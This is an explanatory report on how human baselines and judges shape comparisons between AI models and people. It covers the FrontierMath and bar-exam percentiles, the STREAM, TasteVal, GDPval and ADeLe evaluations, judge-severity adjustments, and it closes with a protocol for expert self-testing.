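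The competition's organisers also picked problems that needed little background or suited the participants' specialities, which helped the humans, but the time limit hurt them. A team that worked on every problem together would have had less than 12 minutes for each, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite. The published percentages count only problems solved, but the teams were trying to maximise points. They earned two for an advanced problem, one for a general problem and a bonus for each subject in which they solved something.

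Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini-medium a score of about 37%, and it had scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the adjustment inflated the human scores to the same degree, the correct figures would be about 15% and 27%. The model's competition score is also uncertain because it is based on only 23 problems. Its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 42%, which covers every human score in the table.

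These results are now out of date. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so the 2025 scores come from a version with many faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, a separate set of exceptionally difficult problems. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.) The competition included no Tier 4 problems, but a model that solves nearly all of them can clearly do more than those teams could in an afternoon, whichever human score is used. It may not outperform people who have more time, since Epoch AI says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and that some take days.

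### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

A badly chosen group can also make an AI system look better than it is, as February's repeat candidates did for GPT-4 on the bar exam. Martínez found no documented source for the 90th-percentile figure in OpenAI's 2023 report. It may have come from a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam. They used a percentile chart that was available online. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so the reference group may have depended on which chart was easy to find.

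Martínez also ranked GPT-4 against each group of candidates on the multiple-choice questions and the essays separately. Each part counts for half of the total score.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

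(Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the last group on the whole exam, and the results section gives the 45th.)

A formula explains the fall between the last two rows. If a share *t* of a group outperforms a system, and the evaluator keeps only the top share *q* of that group, the system's percentile becomes 1 − *t*/*q*, as long as *t* is no larger than *q*. About 38% of first-time candidates outperformed GPT-4, and Martínez's assumptions imply that about 70% of all first-time candidates passed. GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is therefore 1 − 0.38/0.70, or about the 46th. The fall is larger for the essays because more people outperformed GPT-4 on them.

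GPT-3.5, an earlier model, was at the 2nd percentile or lower in every group, so the choice of comparison group hardly affected its rank. The choice matters most when a system is in the middle of the human range, which is also when people are most likely to argue about whether it has reached "human level".

None of these groups changes whether GPT-4 passed. The most common pass mark was 270 and its reported score was 298.

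### Rules for describing the participants

In 2025, Wei and colleagues presented recommendations and a checklist for human baselines at a machine-learning conference. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, they argued that existing baselines were neither rigorous nor well documented enough for comparing people with AI.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite that work for much of their advice on baselines in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They advise researchers to calculate in advance how many participants they need, report the uncertainty in human scores as well as AI scores, and disclose any differences between the human and AI tests, such as the shortened test people often get to save money. They also advise giving people enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. A group that lacks these will set an artificially low baseline, which makes the AI system look more capable,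 and possibly more dangerous, than it is.

A checklist can make these choices visible, but evaluators still have to decide which group suits a particular question, and good baselines are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Even then, two people per task would be too few to show much about how specialists vary.

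STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. If a company compares a model with experts, its report must state how many took part, their specific fields, and their education or experience. To get full credit, the company must also explain how it recruited them and disclose likely sources of bias, such as taking everyone from one research group. Other rules cover the experts' scores, time, tools and incentives.

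In an invented example from the standard, fifteen experts average 62% on a test, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions in their own speciality and 58.3% on another topic. A system that scored 65% on every topic would beat the average expert but lose to the microbiologists in their speciality. Testing experts only in their strongest areas, as the Virology Capabilities Test did, therefore makes them harder to beat than testing every expert on everything.

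STREAM's main weakness is that it assesses how well a study is reported, not how well it was done. A company whose human baseline was three students from one office, given ten minutes each, could score well by disclosing these details. The standard also allows a company to omit a human baseline if it explains why and offers another comparison, such as a more capable AI model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons with increasingly capable models could obscure how capable the models have become in absolute terms.

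*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The companies gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. The reports came out before STREAM, so they show why companies might need such a standard but not whether it has changed their behaviour.

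### The best human attempt

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with a demanding human baseline on designing AI research experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Each participant had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip, and the same AI coding agent carried out everyone's experiments. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best expert attempt on each became the baseline.

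The best of the 20 AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its final results were only 14% better, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. "More than twice as good as the experts" and "slightly better than the experts" would both be defensible summaries.

A best-attempt baseline tends to be higher when more people try the task. The table shows how far the best result is above the expert mean, on average, if experts' results follow a normal curve.

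| Experts per task | Best result, in SDs above the average expert | Percentile of that level among experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50th |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71st |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80th |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88th |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94th |

TasteVal's baseline was the best expert attempt at each task. Each task had three experts on average, so the baseline was probably near the 80th percentile of the kind of expert it recruited. With ten experts per task, the baseline would have been much harder to beat, even if the experts were no more skilled. Different people supplied the best attempts, so no single person had to meet the baseline on all eight tasks.

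Jaffe and Sherburn compared these best human attempts with each AI model's average over six runs, which favours the humans. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's efficiency runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times the human baseline. It accounts for chance in the selection of tasks and in the model's runs, but treats the human results as fixed. Human performance varied greatly, so different experts could have produced a noticeably different baseline, and the lower end of the interval is already close to parity.

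The experts also cost more than the model for the same computing time. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result.

A baseline also applies only to the version of the test that people took. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the baseline to 0.54 times. The experts had known how their work would be scored and might also have been less efficient without that information, so the result doesn't show that they would be twice as efficient as the model on the harder version.

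### Human groups on a scale built for AI

People rarely take more than a few of the benchmarks used to test AI models, which makes it hard to compare people with models across a whole field. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for AI models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the statistical framework behind this index to place groups of people on the same kind of scale, treating each group as another model.

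| Human group | Estimated capability | When AI reached it, according to the Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet |
| Top performer | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The strongest AI model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the last two rows do not reflect the models of late 2026.

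The Lab acknowledges that most of the human groups had only two to four scores each. Its main list has two scores for top performers, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from the best player on GeoBench, a geography test. One of the scores for domain experts is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The committee's position on the scale depends partly on the eight teams' combined score of 35% in the FrontierMath competition, so the competition's small, tailored set of problems and its time limit also affect the scale.

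These gaps make the forecast for top performers more uncertain than its published interval of May 2027 to March 2028 suggests. By the Lab's figures, AI climbed roughly one point between early 2024 and 2025. At about one point a year, placing top performers half a point too high or too low would shift the date by six months, more than the interval allows in either direction.

Putting everyone on one scale also requires roughly the same things to be difficult for people and AI. The Lab removed 8 of 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense, because they didn't meet this requirement. When it included them, the average human came out above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which AI models used to do badly on, while generalists and experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Removing the common-sense tests gives a more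 believable order, but the scale then covers only technical and scientific skills. One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so AI can't have overtaken them in any ordinary sense. The Lab says that reaching the expert level on these benchmarks doesn't mean AI can replace experts at work.

### Levels of AI defined by percentiles

In Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, an AI system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th and Virtuoso at the 99th. It makes sense to count only skilled adults. Most people can't translate Latin, for example, so a system could outperform 99% of all adults at it and still translate badly.

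But the level then depends on who counts as skilled, and the rule from the bar exam shows how much. For example, there might be a task at which only 1% of all adults can outperform a system.

| Adults who count as skilled | System's percentile among them | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99th | Virtuoso |
| The top 50% | 98th | Expert |
| The top 10% | 90th | Expert |
| The top 5% | 80th | Competent |
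| The top 1% | 0 | below Competent |

An evaluator who takes "skilled programmers" to mean their colleagues at a leading company will rate the system lower than one who includes everybody who can write a working program, even if both say they are using the same published scale.

The level can also change while the system stays the same. If a skill becomes popular and the skilled group grows from the top 5% of adults to the top 10%, the system in the table rises from Competent to Expert.

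The highest levels are also the hardest to measure. A random sample of 24 skilled adults has only a 21% chance of including anyone from the top 1%. To have a 95% chance, researchers would need 299 people. If the task took each person 32 hours, and their time were valued at $119 an hour, the rate TasteVal used for its experts, a baseline for that one task would cost more than $1.1 million.

Most evaluators lack the resources to do this and will have to estimate where the 99th percentile lies. Their own rank can then affect the result again, because a specialist who works among the best people in a field may mistake 99th-percentile skill for ordinary competence.

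## Adjusting for the judge and using fixed standards

A human baseline is easiest to use when a test has an answer key. A legal memo, a slide deck or a short story needs a judge, and the judge's own rank in the skill can affect the marks they give both people and AI. Evaluators can limit this effect by controlling what judges see, correcting their marks afterwards, or giving them a written standard to apply.

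### Hiding who did the work

In a blind paired comparison, a judge picks the better of two pieces of work on the same task without knowing who or what produced either. As with the fiction passages, the result doesn't depend on the judge's pass mark. Blinding also stops judges from marking work down because they know it came from AI.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which readers rated identical texts far more positively when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". In other experiments, people preferred AI-written answers and advertisements when they didn't know the source, but the preference shrank once they knew.

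A label doesn't always count against AI, though. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to judge research abstracts. People had written some, a small and now outdated AI model had edited others, and the model had written the rest. Readers who had to guess an abstract's source were right 35 times out of 98, about what chance would predict. Readers who knew the source chose the edited version 55% of the time, while those who didn't know had no significant preference. Those who knew also gave higher average ratings to all three types, even the purely human one.

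The same study gives weaker evidence about how readers' beliefs about authorship affected their ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, readers rated abstracts they thought were human-written higher for conciseness than those they thought were AI-generated (0.78 versus 0.56), but slightly lower for clarity (0.53 versus 0.59). However, readers guessed "AI-generated" only ten times, and they may have done so because they disliked an abstract. Putting different labels on the same text would keep readers' opinions of an abstract from influencing who they think wrote it.

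Even with blind judging, an AI's win rate depends on whose work it is compared with. Suppose a system wins 40% of its comparisons, which a headline could accurately report as "People beat AI 60% of the time." In the noise model used earlier, its skill is *h* + √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.40), or *h* − 0.36, where *h* is the skill of the people it faced and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal curve into SDs. That puts the system at about the 36th percentile if those people were average practitioners, and at about the 82nd if they were at the 90th percentile.

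Blinding also can't make judges notice more or value the same things. The trained writers and lay readers who judged AI fiction saw the same unlabelled passages and still disagreed.

### Human work as anchors

An evaluator can learn how a judge uses a marking scale by mixing the AI's work with human work whose percentile is known. In this invented example, two judges mark three of these human pieces, called anchors, and one piece by an AI system.

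| Work | Judge A's mark | Judge B's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 50th percentile | 2 | 4 |
| Human, 90th percentile | 4 | 6 |
| AI system | 5 | 7 |
| Human, 99th percentile | 6 | 8 |

If the pass mark were 6, judge A would fail the AI and judge B would pass it. But both give it a mark halfway between the marks they give the 90th- and 99th-percentile anchors. If equal steps in marks meant equal steps in skill, that would put the AI at about the 96th percentile.

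The wider range, from the 90th to the 99th percentile, depends only on the order of the marks, so it holds even if a judge uses the scale unevenly. A leading specialist who sees little merit in ordinary work might mark the anchors 1, 1 and 4 and the AI 3, which still puts the AI in that range.

The idea comes from survey research. In the early 2000s, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues wanted to compare answers from countries where people might understand the same scale differently. They asked respondents to rate how much say they had in government, and then how much say several imaginary people had, each described in a short text called an anchoring vignette. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their vignette ratings,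 Mexican respondents ranked higher.

The method requires respondents to apply the same standard to themselves as to the vignettes, and to all understand the vignettes the same way. For AI, each judge has to apply the same standard to the system as to the human anchors, which blinding encourages. The judges also have to agree on which anchors are better. If a judge ranks the 50th-percentile anchor above the 90th, that judge's mark for the AI can't be converted into a percentile.

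Anchors also have to be typical of the people who made them. With the same noise as before, a piece by someone at the 99th percentile is worse than a piece by someone at the 90th about 23% of the time. Evaluators therefore need several pieces at each level.

The order of the pieces matters too. According to *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025), an examiner's mark can shift towards or away from the level of the previous performance. For example, an AI's essay might look poor straight after the best anchor. In a medical examination described in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, some examiners marked videos A and B early and C and D late, while others did the reverse.

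### Severity as a separate term

When many judges mark many pieces of work, evaluators can estimate how severe each judge is. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which Mike Linacre developed in the 1980s, adds a term for severity to the basic Rasch formula:

ln(P*ₖ*/P*ₖ₋₁*) = ability − difficulty − severity − F*ₖ*

P*ₖ* is the probability that the judge gives mark *k*, P*ₖ₋₁* is the probability of the next mark down, and F*ₖ* is how hard it is to gain that extra mark. For pass-or-fail marking, F can be set to 0. Suppose a system with an ability of 2 attempts tasks with a difficulty of 1. A lenient judge with a severity of −0.5 passes it 82% of the time, and a strict judge with a severity of 1.5 passes it 38% of the time. Adjusted for severity, both pass rates give an ability of 2.

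Adjusting for judges' severity works only if the judges mark some of the same work, or are linked through a third judge who shares some with each of them. Suppose judge A marks only system X and judge B marks only system Y. If A's severity and X's ability both rise by 1, every predicted mark stays the same, so no one can tell from the marks whether X is a strong system with a strict judge or a weak system with a lenient one.

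*Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* explains that when different examiners test different students at each medical school site, differences between the examiners are mixed up with differences between the students. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, filmed volunteer students so that examiners at different sites could mark the same performances. AI evaluators can do this more easily by sending the same output to every judge. When specialists each hold their own conversation with a system in their own field, no two of them judge the same output.

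The formula measures severity relative to the other judges. If every judge is a leading specialist, it can't detect that the whole panel is severe. The panel would need to mark human work as well, so that its shared severity affected people and AI equally.

The formula also assumes that a severe judge is equally severe about everything, so it fails when judges value different things. In the earlier invented example, the lay judge and the expert ranked the human passage and the prompted AI in opposite orders. But each judge's marks for the three passages add up to 2.0, so neither looks more severe, and adjusting for severity changes nothing. The human passage and the prompted AI both average 0.5, although neither judge rated them equally. It would be better to report the two judges separately, or to have them mark clarity and voice separately.

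Adjusting for a judge's severity can also go wrong when an expert spots hidden errors in fluent AI work. The expert gives that work lower marks than other judges do, but gives sound human work similar marks. Treating the difference as general severity would raise all of the expert's marks and partly cancel an accurate judgment.

### Training and feedback for judges

Another approach is to train judges to mark more alike. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of examiners in medicine and other health professions. Most of the training had examiners mark example performances and compare their marks with those of colleagues or an expert panel. Some studies found modest gains in accuracy or agreement, while others found little change or more severe marking. In one study, a 90-minute workshop made doctors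 stricter without making them measurably more accurate.

The review includes a randomised trial from 2026 with 171 assessors at 12 medical schools. One group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, reading explanations of the marks and discussing them. The training did not improve accuracy overall. It did make marks for a borderline performance more accurate and reduce the spread among the most unusual examiners, but these were secondary results. If they carry over to AI, examples would help most when a system's work is close to the pass mark.

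Longer training can improve accuracy more. Edwards and colleagues cite a programme by Kogan and colleagues that raised assessors' accuracy to 58.1%, compared with 49.7% without it. The programme required six hours of initial training and three further modules over three months, which few people testing an AI system would accept.

Edwards and colleagues also interviewed 16 examiners about benchmark videos. When their marks differed substantially from the panel's, some examiners adjusted their view and others dismissed the panel's, depending partly on whether they found its explanation convincing. The panel's three members had themselves disagreed at first about whether the student in the borderline performance passed. The pass mark was 16 out of 27, and they initially gave between 14 and 17 marks, then settled on 15 after discussion.

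Telling judges how severe they are may not be enough. Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017), in *“On the same page”?*, showed 16 general practitioners how their marks compared with other examiners'. They found no significant effect of this feedback after allowing for case difficulty, although only eight of the doctors examined both before and after receiving it. There was too little overlap to separate the doctors' severity from their students' ability.

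Sturman and colleagues conclude that the doctors judged their own strictness less accurately after the feedback, but their figures are hard to interpret. If doctors judge themselves accurately, those who rate themselves as stricter should give lower marks. The published correlation between self-rated strictness and marks was positive before the feedback and negative after it, which could mean that the doctors had come to judge themselves more accurately.

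### Tests based on real jobs

A criterion-referenced design measures whether work meets a stated need, such as a budget with correct totals or a contract with every clause the client requested. Tests based on real jobs come close to this, but most still use a professional's work as the standard.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work, and an average task would take an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabelled human and AI work, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. In the team's updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%.

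Newer results are harder to compare with professional performance. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). On an adapted version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. Astra also took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have worked less thoroughly. The 45-point gap doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

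GDPval relies on experts to choose the better work. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If there were no ties and every comparison were equally hard, each expert would have to pick the better work about 82% of the time to produce that rate of agreement (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71). A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time, but only if the disagreements were independent mistakes and not differences in taste. The blinding was also imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

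The score depends on a human norm because the AI's work is compared with work by professionals. These professionals needed at least four years' experience and a record of recognition or promotion, so they were probably better than average in their occupations, but nobody measured their percentile. They also supplied tasks from their own work, while the AI received full instructions and didn't have to find out what the client wanted. The score also doesn't measure how much of the AI's work was usable, since a client might accept a report that lost to a better one, or reject both.

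The Remote Labor Index sets a similar standard with real paid freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best AI agent matched or bettered a human professional's work on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. These scores also depend on which professionals did the projects and on someone's judgment of whether the AI's work is as good as theirs.

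The best available model can still fail a fixed standard set by an employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees, including the two that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another employer might demand less.

### Scales of what a task demands

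ADeLe measures AI without comparing it with any particular person's work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and each level has a written description and three examples. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

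A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester repeated the hardest of these questions 500 times, the model's percentage would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. ADeLe can therefore correct for specialists who mostly set hard questions, if the test covers enough levels.

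Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that these profiles predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. It also explains how a model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one. The models in the original paper are well out of date, but the scales can be extended with harder questions.

People's judgment still affects the ratings. Five of the researchers rated a sample of questions and sometimes disagreed because a question was beyond their expertise. They then discussed their ratings and reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with it (0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement).

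The levels themselves are based on human norms. Zhou and colleagues wanted a group of 10^*l* people to have at least a 95% chance of including someone who could correctly answer a question at level *l*. At level 3, that means about 3 people in 1,000 can answer it. Their rule of thumb, one person in 10^(*l*−1), gives 10 in 1,000 instead.

In principle, each step up any scale should make success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues compared the levels with their estimates for the world's population and found that the steps were very uneven. One step made success about 32 times rarer on the scale for volume of material, about five times rarer for knowledge, and hardly any rarer for comprehension. An AI system at level 4 for both volume and knowledge would therefore rank very differently among people on the two scales.

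Those estimates come from language models and are also uncertain. In checks against known results, the typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but 12 to 16 points on an international test of school mathematics and science. All of ADeLe's questions have objective answers that a program can check, so ADeLe can't replace judges of fiction or slide decks.

### A protocol for an expert's own test

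A specialist who wants to try an AI system can use much of this without a research budget.

1. Record your rank in the skill and the evidence for it, such as a contest rating or an exam percentile.
2. Name the reference group and the decision that the test should inform, such as whether the system could draft routine tax returns as well as a newly qualified adviser.
3. Before seeing any output, write down what acceptable work must contain, in terms that someone else could check.
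4. Take some tasks from your speciality, some from routine work in your field, and some from outside it. Choose the routine tasks at random from recent work, and ask people who know the other fields to set and mark theirs.
5. Fix the number of attempts and the time spent on prompting, and record both.
6. Collect human work on some of the same tasks, including from people in the reference group. Ask a colleague to remove the names, match the formatting and shuffle it with the AI's work.
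7. Have at least two judges of different rank mark some of the same pieces, first against the written requirements and then in pairs. Nobody should judge a pair that contains their own work, because they would recognise it.
8. Report the results for each type of task separately, with the date, the model version and the judges' ranks.

Recording an evaluator's rank lets other people convert a self-referenced result into a percentile. Suppose that, over many tasks, a system loses four out of five comparisons with an evaluator at the 99th percentile. The noise model would place the system at about the 87th percentile. If the evaluator understated their rank as the 90th percentile, the same result would place the system at only about the 54th, so a measured rank is much better than a guess.

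A tax adviser who followed the protocol might report that they are in the top 5% of advisers by exam marks, and that the system met the requirements on 9 of 10 routine returns, 3 of 10 cross-border cases from their own speciality, and 8 of 10 bookkeeping tasks that a colleague set and marked. The success rates are rough because each is based on only 10 tasks. The 95% interval is about 60% to 98% for the routine returns and 11% to 60% for the cross-border cases.
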